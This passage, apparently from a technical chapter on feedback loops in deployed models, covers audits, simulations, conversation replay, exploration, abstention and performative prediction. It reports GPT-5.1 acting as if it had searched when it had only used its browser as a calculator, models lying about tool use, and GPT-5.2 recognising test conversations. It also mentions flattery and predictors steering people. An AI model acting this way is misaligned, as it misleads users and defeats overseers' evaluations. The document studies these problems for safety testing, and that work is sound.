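All these tests compare recorded outcomes, so they can mislead if the records are wrong. Checking the records requires data that the model doesn't influence, such as the health survey that researchers compared with Oakland's drug arrests. For a medical model, the data could come from a random sample of cases that doctors diagnose without seeing the model's output.

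Surveys can reveal large distortions but are often too small to reveal moderate ones. Suppose police software sends more patrols to a district, and recorded burglaries there rise by 40% in a year. In surveys of 1,000 residents before and after, 5% report a burglary each time. A real rise of 40% would have increased that figure to 7%. The difference between two such surveys has a standard error of about 1 point, so the unchanged result is fairly good evidence that the records no longer track actual burglaries. But if recorded burglaries had risen by 10%, the surveys couldn't have shown whether the rise was real, because a real rise would have moved the figure by only half a point.

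The measure used to check for a loop can also become part of it, as house prices did with the Zestimate. If heavy policing makes residents less willing to talk to interviewers, a survey will undercount crime where patrols are most common. The survey also has to cover the same crimes as the police records. A survey of residents misses shop burglaries, so police could record more of them with no change in the survey results.

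### Success rates per unit of effort

Organisations without an independent measure to compare against can divide their results by their effort, for example by counting the crimes found per patrol. As in the urn model, this corrects for how often police visit an area but not for how easily they notice crime there.

A success rate is an average over all the effort spent, but a decision to shift effort depends on the *marginal* result, which is what one more or one fewer patrol would find. Suppose area A has two patrols and area B has one:

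| | First patrol finds | Second patrol would find | Patrols now | Crimes found per patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Area B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Moving Area A's second patrol to B would lose two crimes and gain four, raising the total from 17 to 19, even though A has the higher success rate. A's average is high because of its first patrol, which would stay where it is. Police who compared only the success rates might send even more patrols to A.

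The same problem affects checks for unfair treatment. Suppose officers in two districts search any driver who they think has at least a 20% chance of carrying a weapon, and their judgement is accurate. In the first district, every driver they search has a 25% chance. In the second, half have a 25% chance and half have a 75% chance. Although officers apply the same rule in both districts, searches succeed 25% of the time in the first and 50% in the second, which could wrongly suggest that officers in the first are too quick to search people.

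Police could measure marginal results by adding or removing a few patrols at random and seeing how the number of crimes found changes. A lender could compare default rates among applicants who only just qualified. Neither method shows what would happen far from current practice, such as in an area that police never visit.

### Simulating a loop before launch

Before launch, developers have no live data to check, but they can simulate how a model and its surroundings might affect each other. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for unfairness between groups. Developers specify the design choices they are considering and a range of assumptions about how people will respond. For each combination, the tool simulates many rounds of decisions and responses. It repeats each simulation with different random events until the average is precise enough, then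 uses regression to estimate how much each choice or assumption contributes to the differences in the results.

| | Loans | Opioid risk scores | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 768 | 168 | 105 |
| Gap measured | Approval rates of Black and White applicants | Average scores of men and women | Number of predicted hotspots, relative to crime, across districts |
| Average change in the gap | Up by 3.2% | From 0.3% to 2.9% | From 0.7% to 21.5% |
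| Largest influence | Lending rule | Type of model | Share of crime discovered outside hotspots |
| Variation it explains | 77% | 97% | 69% |

In the loan simulation, a rule that maximised the bank's profit led to less long-term inequality than one that approved the same share of people who would repay in each group. So passing a fairness test at launch didn't prevent a gap from growing later. The choice of rule mattered far more in this simulation than how much a default lowered a borrower's credit score.

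The rankings depend on the ranges tested. In the policing simulation, She and colleagues varied the share of crime discovered outside hotspots from 20% to 50%, but the share discovered inside them only from 80% to 100%. The share discovered outside explains about 15 times as much of the variation as the share discovered inside. Based on the regression's coefficients, that ratio would fall to about 7 if both ranges were equally wide. The order would stay the same, but much of the difference comes from the choice of ranges.

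The regression also can't rank an assumption that never varies. For example, the policing simulation generates its crimes in advance, so patrols never prevent any, whatever the other settings. Yining She and colleagues did not check their results against real deployments, which they say would be very difficult and ethically questionable. They point out that their findings agree with earlier analyses of lending and policing, but this is not strong independent support, because they took many of their assumptions, and the lending data, from earlier studies. FairSense is more useful for deciding what to measure after launch than for predicting how large a gap will become.

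### Replaying real conversations

Developers of language models can test a new model on conversations that people had with an earlier one. Williams and colleagues describe OpenAI's method, which takes a conversation from recent ChatGPT traffic, removes everything after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for misbehaviour. Their study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The models they studied are no longer OpenAI's latest.

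OpenAI's standard tests include difficult prompts that made earlier models fail. Of 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold in the real rate of some kind of prohibited content, replaying conversations predicted the direction of 12, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies in real use, but neither model produced any in response to the difficult prompts. Replaying conversations would also have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. OpenAI wasn't tracking that behaviour at the time.

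A standard test can also fail because the model recognises it as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each standard test as test conversations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

Replaying conversations predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for the calculator behaviour, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

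To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply both to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and to conversations from its own. Because the model was the same, any difference in its failure rate came from the change in inputs. That change caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold for any kind of misbehaviour. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the real product, such as how the model's tools worked. The comparison measures the effect of the shift in inputs but doesn't identify its cause. GPT-5.4 may have caused some of the shift itself, because the later conversations include its own earlier replies.

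Inputs matter more when the conversations are old. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict how often newer OpenAI models would misbehave. On average, predictions for three GPT-5 models were within about a factor of three of the real rates. But errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about using a tool. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains little agentic work.

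Neither study can detect a model changing its users, because the users' messages are fixed. A flattering model might have a low failure rate in replay and still lead people to ask for more flattery over the following months. Both studies also use a language model to judge the replies. It judges the predicted and real replies by the same standard, so some of its mistakes cancel out in the comparison, but misbehaviour it can't recognise goes uncounted in both.

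Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million. They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the uneven sampling, as in the stratified sample above. If a filter selects 0.01% of traffic and all of these failures fall within it, they occur once in 1,000 selected conversations, and a sample of 10,000 should contain about ten. OpenAI has announced a tool called LASER that uses classifiers and reasoning models to find the most useful conversations for safety testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses another source of rare failures, the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt it usually handles safely. Targeted sampling can give a much more precise estimate of the failure rate where failures are suspected,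 but it can't find failures in conversations that the filter never selects.

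## Correcting the loop

The right correction depends on what has gone wrong. A lender that never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid needs repayment data for some of them. If people bring a chatbot questions it can't answer well, its operator has to turn those questions away or send them to someone who can answer them. If people change their behaviour in response to forecasts, the forecaster needs to know how they respond. A remedy for one of these faults can leave the others untouched or make them worse.

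### Sampling what the model would have ignored

*Exploration* means taking some actions at random, or against the model's advice, to learn what happens. Say a lender has 10,000 applicants and its model approves 6,000. The lender also lends to 80 of the 4,000 rejected applicants, chosen at random, so each rejected applicant has a 2% chance of a loan. The lender then sees defaults from 300 of the approved applicants and 16 of the 80 chosen at random.

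The default rate across all the loans is 316 out of 6,080, or 5.2%. That is much lower than the rate the lender would see if it approved everyone, because the loans include so few rejected applicants. *Inverse-probability weighting*, the alternative to the urn repair mentioned earlier, corrects this by dividing each outcome by the chance of observing it. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the classic version in 1952. Let $y_i$ be 1 if applicant $i$ defaults and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_i$ be the chance that the applicant got a loan. The estimated default rate for all $N$ applicants is

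$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{observed}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

A 2% chance gives a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, so each of the 80 borrowers stands for 50 rejected applicants. The estimate is (300 × 1 + 16 × 50)/10,000 = 11%.

The method is right on average. Each outcome enters the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and counts as $y_i/\pi_i$ when it does, so its expected contribution is $y_i$. This holds for any lending rule, as long as every applicant had some chance of a loan and the lender recorded that chance correctly.

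Large weights make the estimate noisy. One more default among the 80 loans would raise the estimate by half a percentage point, and its standard error is about 1.8 points. The lender would get the same precision from about 300 loans to applicants drawn at random from all 10,000. It could reduce the noise by capping the weights at 10 and dividing by the total weight, but the estimate would then be 6.8%, which is much too low. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $1,000, the lender also loses $9,600 on the 80 extra loans.

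Like other kinds of reweighting, this cannot recover information about cases that had no chance of being observed. If police send every patrol to the five highest-ranked of 25 areas, the patrol records will be the same whether the other 20 have no undiscovered crime or a great deal.

Sending a small share of patrols to random areas allows only rough estimates. Suppose police make five patrols a day and send one in 20 to an area chosen at random from all 25. Each low-ranked area then gets fewer than four visits a year. If officers find a crime on 10% of visits, the 20 low-ranked areas together yield about seven discoveries a year. That is enough to roughly estimate their average crime rate, but not to tell which of them has the most crime.

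Exploration can also depend on how uncertain the estimate is. In an earlier example, a lender made 25 trial loans to a type of borrower worth 0.2 units per loan and had a 16% chance of wrongly giving up on that type. If the lender gave up only when the estimate was at least two standard errors below zero, the chance of giving up after those 25 loans would fall to about 0.1%. But it would typically make about 100 loans to a type that loses 0.2 units per loan before giving up, and lose about 20 units.

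### Who pays for random decisions

A lender learns about repayment only from the loans it approves, so it has no reason to deny loans at random. It can learn more by approving extra applicants, who then get the loans they asked for. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that even these approvals can do harm, because a default impoverishes the borrower as well as reducing the lender's profit.

Other organisations can't explore with so little harm. To learn what happens without a treatment, a hospital has to withhold it from someone, which is hard to justify unless doctors don't know whether it helps. A court that released defendants at random would put other people at risk. A random patrol is a mild intrusion, but a random search imposes on someone nobody suspects. It could be fairer than a search based on biased records, since everyone would have the same chance of being searched, but the person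 searched gains nothing from the better data. Police can reduce the harm by randomising where officers patrol rather than whom they stop.

Organisations can also randomise only near the cut-off, where the model predicts little difference between acting and not acting. This limits the expected loss from each random decision, but it provides no information about people far below the cut-off.

### Abstention and referral

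When use has shifted towards inputs that a model handles badly, the operator can have the model *abstain*, which means giving no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. The share of inputs it still answers is its *coverage*. The model from the first section has error rates of 3% on easy inputs and 30% on hard ones, which average 16.5% when use splits evenly between them. If it abstains on 80% of the hard inputs and 5% of the easy ones, its coverage is 57.5% and the error rate on its answers is 7.7%.

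Staff have to handle the other 42.5%. When only 10% of inputs were hard, the same rule referred 12.5% of all inputs, so the shift more than triples their work. Their answers can become training data for the region where the model is weak, much as the expert's answers do in DAgger. Staff also need to check a random sample of the answers the model did give, because the referred cases don't include its confident mistakes.

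Abstention helps only if the user's alternative is more accurate than the model. If the model gets a type of question wrong 30% of the time, refusing to answer helps a user who then asks a doctor who is wrong 10% of the time, but harms one who guesses and is wrong half the time.

How well a model can decline the cases it would get wrong also depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real models with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the ideal model is right 80% of the time, it can answer 80% of cases without error. If it answers 90% of cases, 80/90 = 88.9% of its answers are right. Real models fall short of this, and the usual adjustment to make confidence match accuracy hardly helps, because it mostly rescales the scores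 without changing their order. Combining five separately trained networks improved the order most.

The ranking gets worse when the data shift. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on simple artificial data, on increasingly corrupted images and on cancer images from a hospital outside the training data. As the shift grew, the models fell further below the ideal and became "over-confidently wrong". In the example above, if the model abstains on only 40% of hard inputs, its error rate rises from 7.7% to 13.5% and its coverage rises to 77.5%. An operator who tracked only coverage would think the model had improved. None of the tested shifts came from people responding to a deployed model. The tests show that abstention can fail when it is most needed, but not how badly it would fail in a particular product.

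An operator can also misuse abstention. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny people service while its accuracy stays high. For instance, a lender could make its model report low confidence for applicants the lender doesn't want. Rabanser's defence combines audits of the model's confidence with proof that the operator is running the audited model.

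Limits on permitted use don't rely on the model's confidence. A developer might bar the use of a speech recogniser for languages in which nobody has tested it. Such a rule covers only weaknesses that somebody has found, and it works only if the software can recognise the excluded inputs. iBuyers set themselves such limits because they paid for their own pricing errors. If a vendor doesn't pay for its errors, a contract or a regulator may need to impose the limits.

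### What reweighting can and can't restore

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied how much data an operator needs to certify a model that can abstain, meaning to show statistically that the error rate on its answers is below a set limit. If the limit is 10% and the true error rate is 5%, the operator needs 179 labelled answers for an 80% chance of passing. To certify 50 groups separately, it needs 450 for each group, or 13,407 if the true error rate is 9%. A guarantee is therefore hardest to get for the groups whose error rates are closest to the limit.

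The researchers then tested software that sorts people's requests to an assistant by purpose, changing the data after certification. In one set of tests, they raised the share of requests that the software wasn't built to handle. In another, they kept the requests the same but turned some confident correct answers into errors. The target was 90% precision, meaning at least 90% of the answers given are right.

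| Change | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Keep the old threshold | 75.3% | Not stated |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with the true shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Outcomes changed, 5% severity | Collect new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Outcomes changed, 10% severity | Collect new labels | No threshold passed | 0% |

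Reweighting gives out-of-scope requests more influence when the operator sets the confidence threshold. It restored precision, but the software then answered fewer than half of all requests. A real operator would also have to estimate the new shares, and with estimated shares the software missed its target.

Reweighting had no effect when the outcomes changed but the mix of requests did not, because every weight was 1. New labels helped with the smaller change in outcomes. With the larger change, about a tenth of confident answers had become wrong, which left no margin for other errors under a 90% accuracy target.

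Monitoring was too slow to prevent the extra errors. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% change in outcomes within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

### Estimating how people respond

If outcomes respond to the model, retraining can lead to the worst model available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove this in *Outside the Echo Chamber* with an example in which the model is a single number $\theta$. Deploying the model makes every outcome $z$ equal to $0.75\theta$, and the loss is $-\theta z + \theta^2/2$. On fixed data the best $\theta$ is $z$, so each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, and $\theta$ approaches 0. But substituting $z = 0.75\theta$ into the loss gives a performative risk of $-0.75\theta^2 + 0.5\theta^2 = -0.25\theta^2$, which is highest at 0.

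Miller and colleagues propose estimating the distribution map first and then minimising the performative risk directly. They assume that each data point is a base value plus a shift proportional to the model's parameters, $z = z_0 + \mu\theta$. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Deploy $n$ models with randomly chosen parameters, and record one data point from each deployment.
2. Estimate $\mu$ by fitting a linear regression of the data on the parameters.
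3. Deploy a model with all its parameters set to zero $n$ times. Nobody has anything to respond to, so the data are base values.
4. Without deploying anything else, add $\hat\mu\theta$ to each base value, where $\hat\mu$ is the estimate from step 2, and find the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the shifted data.

The algorithm therefore needs $2n$ deployments. In the credit simulation from *Performative Prediction*, it needed a few thousand data points. A method that improved the deployed model by trial and error hadn't converged after a million. The simulation favoured the algorithm, however, because its applicants responded exactly as the algorithm assumes.

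A real lender would find these deployments hard to accept because some of the random models would rate the riskiest applicants as the safest, and the zero model would give everyone the same score. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that applicants may take years to adapt to a new model. Trying different models on separate groups at the same time would be faster, as long as the groups don't influence one another.

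A bad estimate of the response can be worse than none. In the coin example from the section on performative prediction, the forecast is $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, the coin's own bias $\mu$ is 0.2, and the strength of the response $\varepsilon$ is also 0.2. The performative risk is $0.25 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. A forecaster who deploys $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 0.3$ for 1,000 cases each, all with $x = 1$, should see outcome frequencies of about 70% and 76%. The difference gives an estimated response of 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.07. If the estimate were 0.27, one standard error too high, the forecaster would choose $\theta = 0.43$ and have a performative risk of 0.1895, which is higher than the 0.1875 that plain retraining reaches without estimating the response.

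The assumed form of the response may also be wrong. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023) allows for this by fitting the closest member of a chosen family of distribution maps and optimising on that. Part of the resulting error comes from choosing the wrong family, and more data doesn't reduce it. The rest comes from limited data and halves when the amount of data quadruples. According to the rates that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give, a method that assumes no particular form would need about 2,000 times as much data to halve its error for a model with ten parameters.

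Developers can rule out some bad models without deploying them. They can use data from one deployment to score any other model, and a limit on how strongly people respond also limits how much that score could improve after deployment. When the coin is at its stable point, with a frequency of 75%, a model that forecasts 0% has a loss of 0.75. The response could reduce this by at most 0.3, so the model can't do better than the stable one. This method requires knowing the limit on the response. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a distribution map from real deployments.

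### The risk of steering people

The main objection to minimising performative risk is that it rewards making people predictable. In the radiotherapy example, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive with treatment and 20% without it. If $p$ is the probability of survival, the expected squared error of an accurate forecast is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 if the hospital treats these patients and 0.16 if it doesn't. A system that chose its forecasts to minimise that error, accounting for how doctors would act on them, would therefore lead doctors to withhold treatment.

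*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasts can pass demanding calibration tests and still have high performative risk, and concludes that a good predictor must steer the data. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that such steering could affect inflation, crime and healthcare. It could arise without developers intending it, if a model searches for the forecast with the best expected score or if competition favours companies whose forecasts come true.

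One response is to change the loss that the system minimises. Miller and colleagues say it has to balance accuracy against the model's other effects on people. If the hospital adds a penalty $c$ for each death, the expected loss for patients with fast-growing tumours is $0.24 + 0.6c$ with treatment and $0.16 + 0.8c$ without, so treatment has the lower expected loss if $c$ is above 0.4. The penalty works here because the harm is known and measured, but a harm that nobody thought to include would still add nothing to the loss.

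*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, so that one gains only what the other loses. If both forecast the same event, the unpredictable part of their errors, $p(1-p)$, is the same for both and cancels out. Making the event more predictable therefore gives neither an advantage. Suppose both forecasts for the coin start out accurate, people respond to their average, and one forecaster then exaggerates by 10 percentage points. The average rises by 5 points and the true frequency by 1. The exaggerator is now wrong by 9 points and the rival by 1, so the exaggerator loses. The method relies on the forecasters having similar information and not colluding.

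A forecaster can also predict what will happen given each possible reaction, such as the travel time on a road if half the drivers take it. The forecast affects the outcome only through people's reaction, so holding that reaction fixed removes the incentive to steer the outcome. But feedback is again partial, because only one reaction occurs and nobody can score the forecasts for the others.

Competition between companies may limit steering too. *Performative power* measures how much a firm could change people's data by changing its algorithm, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that firms with a lot of it can steer people towards more profitable outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that, under certain conditions, a firm with little of this power can gain little from steering. In a simple model, competition between just two firms with interchangeable services reduces the power to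 zero. Competition offers little protection from steering by a police force or a hospital, because the people they serve often can't go elsewhere.

### Changing what the model predicts

Some loops persist because the model predicts the wrong thing. To decide whom to treat, a hospital needs to know how much difference treatment makes. In the radiotherapy example, a model that predicted the treatment's effect would have ranked patients with fast-growing tumours first, reversing the order given by predicted survival.

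The hospital couldn't have learned this from its own records, because it had treated everyone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between death rates of 40% and 20%, it would need a trial with about 80 patients in each group. About 16 patients in the untreated group would die because they weren't treated.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a related method that records every prediction and uses it as an extra input when learning to predict the outcome. This can show how similar people fared after different predictions. Data from a single model may not be enough, because the model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same details. Random variation in the predictions can solve this. Coarse categories can also help, since very similar people may fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

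Once developers know how outcomes depend on predictions, they can choose the best prediction for any goal, including survival. But the method assumes that the prediction made about one person doesn't affect anyone else. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a school with a fixed budget breaks this assumption, because extra help for one student leaves less for others.

Another option is to train on outcomes that the system doesn't control, such as the crimes that residents report. Those outcomes can have their own biases, as in the Bogotá simulation. Victim surveys avoid the bias in reporting, but they are usually too small to train a model that ranks individual streets.

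The simplest change is to stop retraining on the system's own records. This ends the loop through the data, but the old errors stay and the model gradually goes out of date. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the speed of the loop. In the urn with crime rates of 10% and 11%, patrols took about 37 years to move 10 percentage points. If an area's true share of crime drifted by 2 points a year, a frozen forecast would be 10 points off after five years, so freezing would do more harm than the loop. In the Oakland simulation with expiring records, the busier region's share of patrols went from a correct 56.7% to more than 90% within 1,000 days, and freezing would probably have been better. An operator can avoid the choice by retraining only on cases that the model didn't influence, such as a randomised holdout, if it can collect enough of them.

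| Fault | Remedy | Requirement | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcomes for rejected or unvisited cases | Exploration with inverse-probability weighting | A known chance above zero of observing every kind of case | Noisy estimates, and harm to people chosen at random |
| Use concentrated on hard inputs | Abstention and referral | Confidence that ranks answers well, and staff for the referred cases | Confident errors after a shift, and people left without help |
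| Use in a known failure region | Limits on permitted use | A way to recognise the excluded inputs | Weaknesses nobody has found |
| A changed mix of inputs | Reweighting | Accurate density ratios | Low coverage, and no benefit if outcomes changed too |
| Changed outcomes for the same inputs | New labels and a new threshold | Enough labels from current use | Errors served before anyone notices |
| Outcomes that respond to predictions | Minimising performative risk | Many varied deployments, and a good model of the response | Steering people towards predictability |
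| Predictions that ignore the effect of acting | Predicting that effect | Similar cases that received different treatment, ideally at random | Harm during the trial, and effects that spread to other people |
| Records shaped by the system's own actions | Outcomes that the system doesn't control | An independent measure of the same thing | Small samples, and biases in the new measure |
| A model that learns from its own effects | Freezing it, or retraining only on cases it didn't influence | A slowly changing world, or enough unaffected cases | Old errors that persist, and forecasts that go out of date |
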